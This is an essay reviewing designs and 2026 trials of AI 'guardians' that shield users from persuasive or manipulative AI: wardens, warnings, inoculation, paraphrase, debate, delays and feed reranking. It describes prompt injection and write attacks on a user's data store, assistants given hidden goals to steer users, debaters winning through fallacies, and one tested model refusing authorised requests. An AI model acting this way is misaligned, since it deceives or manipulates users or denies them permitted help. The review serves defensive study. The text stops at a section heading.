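Forethought's guardian watches for things the user is about to do, so it would let the letter through. It also looks for signs of tiredness and hurry and for risks to relationships, so it might step in if the user began a furious reply at one in the morning. It could offer to hold the reply until after breakfast, and make the same offer if the user started writing a resignation from the campaign. In both cases it would delay the user's action without blocking the argument that prompted it.

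Gwern's digital twin would read the letter before the user did. He wants it to screen every message, having learned that his great-aunt had let her voicemail fill up because of phone scams and now relied on her daughter to screen her calls. The twin learns by dynamic evaluation, which means it keeps training on new text as it arrives, and it asks the user questions when it is unsure. Gwern hopes to reduce these interruptions to a few hard questions a day. But a twin trained on thirty years of campaign emails might predict the user's reply so confidently that it answers the letter without asking. Gwern also requires a guardian to help its user develop their ideals, which is a reason to deliver the letter. The twin would have to recognise the letter as a chance for such development, even though it could predict the user's first reaction perfectly.

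Tarsney's system would probably ignore the letter, since he designed it for AI-generated content. If the friend had drafted the letter with an AI, the system could add a note about the cost of reactors. Tarsney would train it by rewarding notes that move people's beliefs toward those that people have been observed to reach after sustained inquiry, or by asking people to score the notes after investigating for themselves. He would accept a legal requirement to use such systems only with very strong assurances of political neutrality, such as collecting the human feedback from a random sample of the population. This would prevent a company from choosing sympathetic judges, though the sample could still share a popular mistake about nuclear power.

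An agent like Pentland's would have no obvious reason to interfere. The duty of loyalty mainly protects against conflicts of interest, and the friend is not paying anyone. If the user had told the agent to block arguments for nuclear power, a duty to obey would favour blocking the letter, but a duty of care might favour checking with the user first.

Schneier's data store would affect the letter only through a guardian that used it. The user could see the entry "opposes nuclear power" and mark it as out of date. The store would also have to resist what Schneier calls write attacks, in which someone adds to or changes the user's data. An attacker who altered that entry could get a guardian to defend a view the user had never held.

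### Which self to serve

Schneier complains that current assistants can't distinguish who we are from who we have been. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) calls a closely related difficulty the Anchoring Problem. An adviser can "drop anchor" by holding to the values the user started with, which may obstruct a sincere change of mind. It can also "chase the horizon" by adopting whatever values the user now claims to hold, which may indulge a passing whim.

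Lang imagines an adviser that builds one model of the user as they are and another of the person they want to be, and gives advice meant to narrow the gap. Suppose the campaigner reads the letter and asks for help in resigning. The adviser objects that they have always wanted to be a steadfast opponent of nuclear power, and the campaigner rejects this description. Lang offers three explanations:

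1. The adviser's models were wrong. Perhaps the campaigner always cared about clean air and never much about reactors.
2. The models were right, but the campaigner has changed.
3. The models are still right, and the campaigner is denying it out of weakness or lack of self-knowledge. Perhaps they are tired of weekly meetings and have found a respectable excuse.

"I never believed that" points to the first explanation and "I no longer believe that" to the second, but someone in the third situation might say either. Lang proposes *co-reasoning*, in which the adviser and the user question each other and both must give reasons. The adviser might ask what in the letter was convincing, and whether the campaign had ever felt this tiring before. Feeling guilty of self-betrayal suggests weakness, while feeling estranged from the old view suggests a real change. Neither sign is conclusive. Lang mentions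 Huckleberry Finn, who feels guilty about helping Jim escape from slavery although he is doing the right thing.

An abrupt, important and poorly explained change in the user's values requires more justification than a small one. The user has to show only that the change is real, not that the new values are better. If the adviser remains unconvinced, it doesn't update its models, but it can't veto what the user does. This seems mild in an adviser, but in a guardian that also screened messages, an outdated model would continue to determine what the user saw.

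Lang's list also has no separate entry for manipulation by someone else. If a skilled manipulator converts a campaigner, the campaigner really has changed, so the second explanation fits. The manipulator will probably also have supplied good answers to the adviser's questions, and a sincere convert who explains themselves badly could do worse in the same conversation. Co-reasoning is therefore better at distinguishing conviction from weakness than honest persuasion from manipulation.

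Gwern's twin risks holding the user to their old views. It would assign a very low probability to "I've come round to nuclear power", whether the user had thought hard about the letter or fallen for a trick. If the probability is equally low in both cases, it is no evidence about which has happened. A month of new emails would make up only about 0.3% of a thirty-year record, so the twin might keep treating the new view as suspicious for some time unless its training gave recent text extra weight.

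Gwern proposes resolving uncertainty by asking the user and training the twin on the answer. This works when an attacker has fooled the twin but not the user. If the attacker has persuaded the user, the user will confirm the change and the twin will learn it. *Screencasts could be scalable data evals for single user*, a draft response to Gwern, suggests testing whether a twin can predict the user's responses in a recording of their browsing that it has not seen. This would measure how well the twin knows the user's habits, but not whether it can recognise a good reason to abandon one.

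Forethought avoids tying the user to the past by aiming at later endorsement. But suppose the guardian predicts that the campaigner will change sides if they read the letter and go on campaigning if they don't, and that either way they are 90% likely to be glad of it a year later. Later endorsement can't settle which future is better, and someone won over by propaganda could also be glad they changed their mind. The guardian needs a further standard for deciding which changes are improvements, such as Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions.

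The standard works much better for the furious reply, because the user would probably regret sending it regardless of how the argument about reactors turned out. Forethought's related design for news feeds would ask users a few days later what had been worth reading, with occasional longer interviews. Their answers should reveal wasted evenings, but not persuasion whose victims remained persuaded. Forethought also concedes that people may struggle to know what they want from what they read.

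The designers also cannot let each user set the rule for recognising genuine changes of value. Lang points out that users who could personalise this rule could also revise it, and the adviser would then have to use the old rule to decide whether to accept the new one. The designers therefore have to choose a theory of how people change, even if the adviser is fairly neutral between moral theories.

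### A guardian weaker than the persuader

A personal guardian may be less capable than the AI it faces. Gwern expects his to cost over $1,000 a month at 2026 prices, and a persuader with more money could run a better model. He relies on periodic upgrades and on an advantage he thinks defenders have. He also speculates that a twin would resist prompt injection, the use of text in a message to give an AI instructions, because it would read the message as the user would and have no reason to obey. This is plausible for a crude demand to send passwords to a stranger, but less so for a message that imitates the user's own way of thinking.

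Tarsney gives two reasons why a weaker defender might still succeed. First, it is easier to lead people towards what they would believe on reflection, because it is often enough to show them the evidence and give them time. Second, a liar has to keep each new statement consistent with earlier ones, while true statements can't contradict each other. He also notes that most scams fool only a tiny fraction of their targets, and that Einstein could not persuade the world to give up nuclear weapons.

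The conspiracy-theory experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues give mixed support to the first reason. Debunking had a large advantage only when the AI had to be accurate, but the success of their follow-up rebuttals suggests that a defender who speaks last can do well. The second reason doesn't apply to one-sided persuasion, since a persuader who states only truths has no lies to keep consistent.

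Tarsney accepts that a dangerous AI might need to succeed only once or twice. If a guardian stops 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of twenty gets through is 64%. He would therefore give defenders artificial advantages, such as full information about the AI they monitor and permission to test it in thousands of simulated situations. A company or regulator could arrange this for systems it controls, but a private guardian reading a stranger's message usually could not.

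### A guardian with too much influence

A guardian strong enough to resist every persuader might influence its user more than any of them, which Lang calls the interference problem. People tend to give machines more authority than they deserve, so a user may accept the guardian's false claim about their values and then make it true by acting on it. For example, someone whose guardian tells them every week that they have always been a committed campaigner may become more committed. Lang thinks the danger is greatest for isolated or impressionable people who consult the guardian constantly.

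Gwern's rule is that a guardian must not steer its user except in ways that derive from the user. This would be hard to check when the guardian and user learn from each other. Suppose the guardian's view of nuclear power shifts slightly every month and the user, who trusts it, follows. Comparing their views would show no disagreement. Forethought's measure has a similar weakness, because a guardian could earn its user's later endorsement either by giving better advice or by making the user easier to please.

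Lang suggests that an adviser should by default keep to text and plainly stated facts, and notes that advertisers, campaigns and friends already influence people without their oversight. He also thinks many separate assistants are less dangerous than one central system. That would be true if the assistants made different errors, but if most of them ran on the same few models, they could give thousands of campaigners the same bias, worded differently for each person.

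### Providers with other interests

The company that supplies a guardian might profit from influencing its users. Consumer Reports' *Building Trusted AI Agents for Consumers* warns that agents could become "sophisticated sales funnels". Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* recommends a duty of loyalty for developers and deployers of consumer agents, particularly in fields such as finance and healthcare.

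*AI agent agency* doubts that the law of human agents transfers easily to AI. Fiduciary duties, which require people such as trustees to put a client's interests first, restrain agents who would otherwise pursue their own advantage. An AI has no selfish motive to restrain or reputation to lose, and it follows rules from its trainers, provider and user at once. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026), a report for the Stanford initiative that Pentland leads, avoids part of this difficulty by using a contract to place the duties on the provider, which does have money and a reputation to lose. Greenwood reviewed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found none that accepted a duty of loyalty. Even Consumer Reports, a partner in Pentland's project, denies any fiduciary relationship in its user agreement.

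Greenwood also tested whether an AI would follow such a contract. He gave the duties to GPT-4o mini, a small and now outdated model, and ran it through 47 scenarios. An AI judge passed 33 of its 40 responses in consumer scenarios and all 7 in business ones. Some failures came from excessive caution, when the model refused requests that the user had authorised. It passed all three scenarios that tested for conflicts of interest. The result shows that a model can follow explicit duties in simple cases, but three scenarios are weak evidence about kickbacks, and the test provides almost no evidence about whether a provider could quietly bias how a guardian treats political letters.

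### Switching to a guardian that agrees

Center for the Digital Future's *AI double agents* expects some assistants to secretly serve advertisers, but sees competition as a safeguard, since users who notice can switch. Users are much less likely to notice a guardian that withholds arguments. Schneier's data store would make switching easier, since any model the user chose could read the same records.

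Easy switching also makes it easier for a user to leave a guardian because it was honest. Suppose the campaigner's guardian delivers the friend's letter and asks, as Lang recommends, why the campaigner dismissed it so quickly. If a competitor promises never to raise the subject, the campaigner could move thirty years of records to it in an afternoon, much as Shlegeris's devout Christian switches to an AI that supports their faith. Forethought worries that the people who would gain most from help with reflection may be the least likely to want it.

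Lang considers the objection that personalised advisers would isolate people with their own values, and replies that many would encourage their users to engage with others. An adviser to someone who wants to be a better father should tell him to spend more time with his family and listen to them. A campaigner who wants to win over opponents likewise has a reason to read the letter. Lang accepts that an adviser might deepen the isolation of someone whose ideal is radical self-reliance, but attributes this to the ideal. That is a fair defence of the adviser, but it offers little to a friend who spent a week writing a twelve-page letter that may go unread.

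## What trials of AI monitors and warnings show

In 2026 several research groups tested much simpler guardians on real people. Their monitors and warnings weakened the influence of persuasive AI, in some cases by half or more. People may have become more discerning, or only harder to influence. A trial can show which only if it also measures how people respond to honest persuasion, and most of these trials didn't.

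### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory describes how people sort things into two kinds, such as manipulative and honest messages. *Sensitivity* is how well they tell the two kinds apart. *Response bias* is how readily they give one answer rather than the other. Let *H* be the share of manipulative messages that a reader calls manipulative, and *F* the share of honest messages that the reader wrongly calls manipulative. If *z* converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve, then sensitivity is

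*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

and response bias is

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

A lower *c* means that the reader is quicker to suspect manipulation. Here are three invented readers:

| Reader | *H* | *F* | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 50% | 16% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Trained, more suspicious | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Trained, more discerning | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0.0 |

Both trained readers catch 84% of the manipulative messages, so they would look equally successful in a trial that used only manipulative messages. An uneven mix can also mislead. If three-quarters of the test messages are manipulative, the suspicious reader judges 75.5% of all the messages correctly and the untrained reader 58.5%, although they are equally good at telling the two kinds apart.

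### A second model that advises the user

Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, did include honest assistants. Their 120 participants each made four decisions while talking to an AI:

- which of two candidates to hire
- how much of their computer to open to a coding assistant
- whether to present a bold or a safe plan to a board
- which of three funds to invest in

For each participant, two of the four assistants were honest and two had a hidden goal, such as selling the fund with a high broker's fee. Some participants had a *warden*, a second language model that read the conversation. After each of the assistant's messages, the warden either sent the participant a private note or sent nothing. It couldn't block or rewrite messages, and it was a weaker model than the assistants with a hidden goal.

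The adversary got the decision it wanted 65.4% of the time without the warden and 30.4% of the time with it. Its success rate fell by 45 percentage points in the investment scenario, 39 in file access, 38 in the board pitch and 19 in hiring, though the drop in hiring was not statistically significant.

The warden also made participants with an honest assistant less likely to reach the right decision, by 8.6 points on average. The effect was largest in hiring and investment. In hiring, the warden too often mistook discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. In one note, it criticised the assistant for raising doubts about a candidate just after the participant chose that person, "aiming to unseat your decision". But an honest adviser also has to raise doubts when they see someone about to make a mistake. In the investment scenario, the warden told one participant to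 stick with a fund called Anchor because it had the best expected value, but warned another that the broker kept emphasising Anchor. It also reinforced some participants' worries about the worst case, although their stated goal was to maximise returns.

The adversary lost far more influence than the honest assistant, which suggests that the warden made people more discerning, but general distrust could produce a similar pattern. Suppose people choose correctly 80% of the time on their own, 95% with an honest assistant and 35% with an adversary. If they ignored all advice, the adversary's success rate would fall by 45 points and the honest assistant's by only 15. The trial had no group that decided without an assistant, so its results can't rule out general distrust.

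Wachowiak and colleagues also ran simulations in which language models played the users, and these offer some evidence that the warden itself could tell adversaries from honest assistants. It sent more than twice as many high-risk warnings about adversaries as about honest assistants. Adversaries also succeeded 23 points less often when the warden gave reasons for its warning than when it sent only a fixed warning of risk.

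### When a warden does more good than harm

Whether the warden helps overall depends on how many conversations are malicious. Suppose 10 conversations in 100 are malicious and 90 are honest. The warden prevents 10 × 0.35 = 3.5 bad outcomes and costs 90 × 0.086 = 7.7 good ones. If both matter equally, the user would be better off without it. In general, if a share *p* of conversations is malicious, the warden breaks even when

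0.35 *p* = 0.086 (1 − *p*),

which gives a *p* of about 20%.

| Malicious conversations per 100 | Bad outcomes prevented | Good outcomes lost | How many times more a bad outcome must matter for the warden to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 8.5 | 24 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 7.0 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 17.5 | 4.3 | 0.25 |

The trial resembled the last row, since half of its conversations were malicious. The 8.6-point estimate comes from only about 240 honest conversations, so the break-even point is uncertain too. If the true loss were 4 points, the warden would break even when about 10% of conversations were malicious. If it were 13 points, the break-even point would be about 27%.

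Being manipulated and rejecting honest advice often do unequal harm. Losing one's savings to a dishonest broker is much worse than choosing a slightly inferior fund, so a warden could be worth having against fraud even if only one conversation in a hundred were malicious. But if a warden persuades a church member to dismiss a former treasurer's genuine bank records, the member may lose more than they would have lost to a typical manipulator.

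Some of the lost "good outcomes" also reflected sensible caution. Participants who refused to open a folder to the honest coding assistant usually offered something narrower, such as uploading the one file it needed or pasting in the text, which let the assistant do its work while exposing less. If half of the losses in the example were harmless like this, the number lost would fall from 7.7 to 3.9, close to the 3.5 bad outcomes prevented. In the board pitch, however, the warden moved people who had an honest assistant *towards* the better choice. The 8.6-point average includes that gain, so the losses elsewhere were larger on average.

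The simulations tested wardens of different strengths in 14 scenarios. Adversaries succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden, 13.5% with one no more capable than the simulated user, and 10.8% with one as capable as the adversary. This supports Tarsney's hope that a weaker defender can protect against a stronger persuader. But wardens also cut honest assistants' success by 14.8 percentage points, so they would break even if about 40% of assistants were malicious. Simulated users followed the warden's advice against adversaries more closely than real people did, so these figures are more useful for comparing wardens than for predicting their effect on real people.

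### A barking dog and a choice of hotels

Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, tested a monitor that appears beside the chat as a cartoon dog and barks when it detects a suspicious message. Their 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot. The researchers had scripted 10 of its 28 replies to contain "dark patterns", such as flattery, invented personal memories, or a warm description of one hotel beside a curt description of another. They divided the participants into five groups of 30:

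| Protection | Steered suggestions that participants followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing and a writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Warning during the chat that the user could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning during the chat that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warning made a statistically significant difference compared with no protection. The two kinds of warning did not differ significantly, so the trial doesn't show that having to write a reply does harm. The groups were also small enough that the trial could have missed real benefits from the briefings.

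Participants rarely noticed the manipulation. They could flag any message they thought contained a dark pattern, but 80% flagged none of the scripted ones. The group with the dismissable warning did not flag significantly more than the unprotected group, and reported no greater awareness of manipulation afterwards. Recognising manipulation and resisting it may therefore be separate skills. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also note that their monitor acts as a second persuader, since it changed people's decisions without increasing their reported awareness, and they want independent auditors to check such monitors.

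The trial had no honest chatbot for comparison. Participants also made choices after neutral messages, but the published compliance rates cover only the steered choices. A lower compliance rate isn't always an improvement, because a suggestion that follows a compliment may still be good. The hotel choice is better evidence, because one hotel cost more and had lower public ratings. Half of the unprotected group chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those who received the dismissable warning.

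### Labels on a harmful adviser

In Smith, Eslami and colleagues' *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), 488 participants asked an AI for advice on a topic they were unsure about. The AI had secret instructions to steer them towards something harmful, such as taking high risks with their money. After its third reply, about half of the participants saw a notice that the AI could be manipulative, and labels under its manipulative replies. They could open a reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve.

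Participants' beliefs moved 15.3 points out of 100 in the direction the AI was pushing without the labels, but only 3.3 points with them. Participants with labels still went along with the AI in 40.5% of their messages. They challenged its motives in only 4.6%, and more often disputed what it said or asked for something more specific.

These labels were much more reliable than a real guardian's would be, because the researchers took them from the AI's own plan for each reply. Their classifier, which inferred the tactics from the text, barely agreed with human annotators. They also tested only a harmful AI, so the result would have looked equally good if the labels had made people reject whatever the chatbot said.

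### A short warning about an AI's motives

A much simpler protection is a one-paragraph warning before the conversation starts. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a warning that companies or others can prompt language models to persuade, and that a model may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced political persuasion by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%). Without a warning, opinions moved by about 8 points out of 100 on average. In the second experiment, also telling some participants which side the AI would argue for made no detectable difference.

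The warning was true, since the AI had been told to persuade, but nobody knows whether halving the AI's influence was too much or too little. The issues, such as housing density and traditional family ties, were contested, and the experiments didn't measure what participants would have thought about them in semi-ideal conditions. The AI always argued against the participant's existing opinion, except with people near the middle of the scale. The warning therefore mostly left people closer to their original opinions, which is also what someone who wanted to protect their conclusions would want.

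Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in general trust in AI, which they take as a sign that the warning was at least partly targeted. This is mildly reassuring, but a rating of general trust doesn't show how someone would respond to an honest argument. Orchinik and Rand leave the effect on beneficial persuasion to future research. In the debunking experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, a similar notice didn't detectably reduce the AI's persuasive effect, but the wording and the topic were different.

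### Teaching people the techniques

Psychologists disagree about whether *inoculation*, or prebunking, makes people generally suspicious, as Max Lerner feared propaganda analysis would. Inoculation shows people weakened examples of manipulation so they can recognise it later. In the best-known version, a browser game called *Bad News*, the player acts as a producer of misinformation.

*Good News about Bad News* reported an early randomised trial in which a game lowered players' reliability ratings of misleading headlines by 0.60 standard deviations. The game had used different headlines, so players weren't just remembering examples. But their ratings would also have fallen if they had become suspicious of all headlines. A later reanalysis, which Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, found more scepticism but no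 improvement in telling misleading headlines from reliable ones.

The choice of headlines can affect whether a game appears to work. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* describes a test where the false items initially look believable and the true ones doubtful. General suspicion can then lower belief in the false items more, because belief in the true ones is already low, so the game seems to have taught people to tell them apart. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* found that after playing, people rated one set of false headlines as less reliable (2.41 instead of 2.66) but rated another set about the same (2.40 and 2.36).

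The largest reanalysis supports the game's defenders. In *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026) combined 33 experiments with 37,025 people in total and found that both games and videos improved discrimination. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls this a direct rebuttal of the earlier reanalysis, which covered only eight studies, and quotes the researchers' conclusion that inoculation does not induce response bias. However, in *Re-examining the bad news game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) found no evidence that the game helped people tell true Indian headlines from fake ones. Both findings can be right, since training can help on average and still fail with particular headlines, but the average improvement makes it hard to argue that inoculation only teaches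 people to be suspicious.

Training can also improve people's judgement of only one side's claims. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* looked separately at statements supporting climate action and statements favouring delay, with true and false examples of each. An accuracy-focused inoculation made people slightly better at recognising false statements for delay. It did not make them reject true statements for delay, which is evidence that it did not make them generally suspicious. But it also did not help them recognise false statements *for* action. A swap test of the participants would have found this gap.

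Guo and colleagues tried to prevent suspicion directly. They briefed people on 13 groups of persuasion strategies and reminded them that a claim isn't false just because it uses one. In their trial, 749 Americans each rated the believability of 20 claims from 1 to 7. True claims averaged about 5.1 with or without the briefing. The gap between ratings of true and false claims grew by 0.23 points with the briefing, which was not statistically significant. For claims that participants found unfamiliar, the gap grew by a statistically significant 0.42 points.

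The briefing therefore doesn't seem to make people cynical, and may help them judge claims they know little about. However, the true claims came from news outlets and official sources, and probably used more sober language than most attempts at persuasion. A harder test of the reminder would use true claims that appeal strongly to fear or group loyalty, such as an honest warning about a dangerous tumour.

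### Warnings given to the guardian

An AI guardian could become indiscriminately suspicious too. Guo and colleagues gave their briefings to language models and asked them to rate claims about events after their training. Without a briefing, Gemini 2.5 Flash rated true claims 0.88 points more believable than false ones. Learning the persuasion strategies reduced this gap to 0.44, because the model came to doubt true claims more but not false ones. Adding the reminder that persuasion isn't proof of falsehood increased the gap to 1.96. The strategies made GPT-4o mini more discerning even without the reminder, so the effect of the same instruction can vary by model.

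*Beyond Belief* (2026) compared ways of warning three other language models about misinformation, and measured sensitivity as the chance that a model ranks a random true claim above a random false one. Most of the warnings changed response bias more than sensitivity. With Llama 3.1 8B, several interventions shifted bias (*c*) by about 0.3 but changed sensitivity by less than 0.005. A few warnings did improve sensitivity. A plain forewarning raised Gemma 2 27B's score from 0.755 to about 0.82, whereas generated examples of misinformation lowered it to about 0.68. These are small or older models, and a current one might respond differently. A designer who tells a guardian to be alert to manipulation would still need to test the guardian on honest messages.

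### What the trials have not covered

All four trials of monitors and AI-motive warnings measured their effects within a single session. Over months, users might come to depend on the warnings or learn to ignore them, especially if most were false alarms. A persuader could also use those months to win a user's trust or lead them slowly to one ideology, as in Dai's example. None of the trials tested a monitor against a persuader trained to get past it, or against one that stated only truths but chose them to mislead.

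None of the participants had asked to have a belief protected. In the warden trial, researchers could score the decisions because one candidate was stronger and one fund had the highest expected return. They could not score beliefs about a religious doctrine in the same way. A trial could recruit people who want their faith protected and send them honest and manipulative messages both for and against it. The results would show whether the guardian protected their reasoning or their conclusions. The researchers would also need to put some participants in roughly semi-ideal conditions to find out whether the messages the guardian delivered had helped or misled them.

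## Designs that protect users and still deliver arguments

The monitors in the 2026 trials left each message unchanged and added a comment. A guardian could intervene more without blocking the message. For example, it could reword the message, answer it, move it down the queue, or hold back the user's response. We can compare what still reaches the user under each design by putting one message through all of them.

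A stranger sends a church member this message: "Only a coward would stay in that church. The elders have mortgaged the building three times since 2021 without telling the members, as the land registry shows. The roof fund is empty. Resign tonight, before they come for your savings."

The mortgages are in the registry, and the elders did keep them secret, so the message contains a good reason to distrust the elders. But the roof fund is empty because the elders spent it on a new roof, which the sender knows and leaves out. The sender also invented the deadline.

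| Design | Insult and deadline | Secret mortgages | Explanation of the empty fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral restatement | Gone | Reach the user if the rewriting is accurate | Still missing |
| Omitted facts and opposing case | Reach the user | Reach the user | Present if the guardian finds it |
| Debate between two AIs | Gone, unless a debater repeats them | Reach the user, with a reply | Present if a debater finds it |
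| Delayed decision | Reach the user, but the deadline loses its force | Reach the user | Still missing |
| Lower rank | Reach the user only after much scrolling | Reach the user only after much scrolling | Still missing |
| Log of withheld messages | Reach the user on request | Reach the user on request, or in a sample | Still missing |

### Restating the argument in neutral words

The guardian picks out the claims and reasons in a message and writes them plainly, with the original one click away. The church member would read that someone accuses the elders of secretly mortgaging the building three times, says the roof fund is empty, and urges members to resign.

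A designer might use a model weaker than the persuader to paraphrase the persuader's messages. A strong persuader may have chosen each phrase for its effect on one reader, and a weak model that can't detect such a pattern probably won't reproduce it. The same model could paraphrase the user's replies, so that the persuader learns less about what persuades the user. But a weak model is more likely to misunderstand a difficult argument.

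Rewriting can unintentionally change an argument. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had three language models edit 86 student essays about self-driving cars. The models significantly changed the meaning even when told to correct only the grammar. One student had written that the perks did not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps America is not ready". In the edited version, the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and the "perhaps" was gone. A second model could compare the two versions and catch a reversal like this, though it might miss a lost "perhaps".

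A paraphrase can also improve a bad argument. *CLEAR* (2025), which evaluated how language models rewrite arguments, found that the rewrites were generally shorter, more coherent and more persuasive. A guardian's paraphrase should be only as coherent as the original and should keep its gaps.

Some evidence suggests that milder wording helps people listen. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) describes a test in which conservatives read headlines from the liberal outlet MSNBC, some with the emotive words replaced. Across the whole project, the researchers found that interventions by language models made partisans more receptive to the other side. The models also overestimated their own effectiveness, so a guardian shouldn't be relied on to evaluate its own paraphrases.

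Neutral wording also removes legitimate emotion. A former member's account of being afraid to leave, for example, would convey less. A persuader can also get around the design by relying on content instead of tone. The sentence about the roof fund is already neutral, so it would pass through unchanged and still mislead.

### Adding omitted facts and the opposing case

A guardian can instead deliver the message intact and add what the sender left out. In this case, it would explain that the elders spent the fund on a roof. It could also include the strongest argument for staying, perhaps that the church would have closed without the loans.

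The member may read the note as a rebuttal of everything the sender said, including the legitimate claims. The new roof does not rebut the point about the secret mortgages, so the note should list the sender's claims that it does not rebut.

The attached case may also be unintentionally weak. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that language models argued more persuasively for positions they already held. The judges were also language models, and the researchers call their measure of the debaters' beliefs relatively weak. If people respond similarly, a guardian whose model sides with the critics will write a weak defence of the elders, and it would often do better to quote the elders' own.

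A capable persuader could choose facts whose context is private, so the guardian can't find it. The persuader could also discredit the note in advance by predicting what it will say ("they'll tell you it went on the roof"), as the pastor discredited the historians.

### Debate between two AIs

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a judge picks the winner. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. A guardian could stage such a debate about whether to leave the church and let the member question both sides.

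In studies up to 2024, debate between strong models helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Without that advantage, debate didn't consistently beat asking the judge directly.

More recent experiments compare debate with advice from a single AI that argues for the wrong answer about half the time. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people with mainstream or sceptical views of COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose little-known developments in science and technology as topics and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about their topic.

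| Experiment | Correct before and after a single adviser | Correct before and after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

The second debate result is less impressive than it looks. The judges' accuracy was below 50% before the debate, so tossing a coin would have raised it by almost nine points. After the debate, they still chose the wrong answer more than 40% of the time.

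A guardian might save the user time by judging the debate itself, but the evidence for this is weaker. When Carro and colleagues used language models as judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall was not statistically significant.

Debaters can also win by means other than evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had two AIs argue over who was guilty in a detective story. In most versions, one debater used extra length, jargon, a logical fallacy or an anchor (early information that influences how people judge what follows). The debater who was right used each tactic in some versions, and the one who was wrong used it in others. Among 369 readers, the tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them (95% confidence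 interval 2.9 to 14.2). Only 30% of readers could identify which side had used them.

This probably overstates the effect of a typical trick, because Liu and colleagues kept only versions that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge. They also had no group that read only one side, so the result doesn't show that debate is worse than no debate. But it does show that letting the other side reply doesn't cancel the effect of presentation. Speaking order also mattered, with readers right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. A guardian could put the two cases side by side, in neutral words and at equal length. That would deal with length and jargon, but a faithful paraphrase of a fallacious argument can still contain the fallacy.

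### Delaying the decision

As in Forethought's sketch, the guardian would deliver the whole message immediately but hold a resignation letter until the next day. The member would still receive every argument, without the pressure of the false deadline, and would have time to ask the elders about the mortgages.

Delays are a problem for decisions with real deadlines. If the members were voting that night on a fourth mortgage, a day's delay would make the user miss the vote. The guardian could limit delays to steps that are hard to undo and let the user override any delay. A single click would be enough, since requiring a written reply had no detectable advantage in the trial by Poonsiriwong and colleagues.

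Hackenburg and colleagues measured fading only after five months or more, so their results don't show how much waiting a single day helps. A patient persuader could also keep writing during the delay, or ask for a series of small steps, each too minor to trigger it.

### Lowering a message's rank

Researchers have tested what happens when someone other than the social media company reorders people's feeds. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,256 American users of X during the 2024 presidential campaign for *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, published in *Science* in 2025. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four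 of these counted as hostile. After three days without changes, the extension moved hostile posts down some people's feeds for a week and added more of them to other people's.

People who saw fewer hostile posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale than a control group, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans.

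Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that concerns about censorship had made them careful not to remove anything. Yet the first version of the paper reported that exposure to the hostile posts fell by 91.2%. Few people scroll far enough to find a demoted post, so for most users a low rank is close to deletion. Most participants (74.2%) also said they noticed no effect on their experience. An unnoticed change is useful in an experiment, but a guardian should tell its user what it has moved.

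The study measured warmth, not good judgement, and some hostile posts may have been right about the other party. Opposition to bipartisanship is also a political position, so the scoring partly filtered posts by the position they took, although no post was ranked lower for that reason alone.

A longer experiment found smaller effects. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) gave 9,386 people either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other by about 1.5 points out of 100, and had no detectable effect on knowledge of the news. Some alternatives replaced posts as well as reordering them, so the average doesn't isolate the effect of reordering.

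Ranking the message about the elders low would hide what it says about the mortgages along with the insult. A persuader could avoid the low rank by writing calmly, or could send so many versions that users saw some of them anyway. The guardian could protect good arguments by guaranteeing each demoted message a prominent place within a week.

### A log of what the guardian withheld

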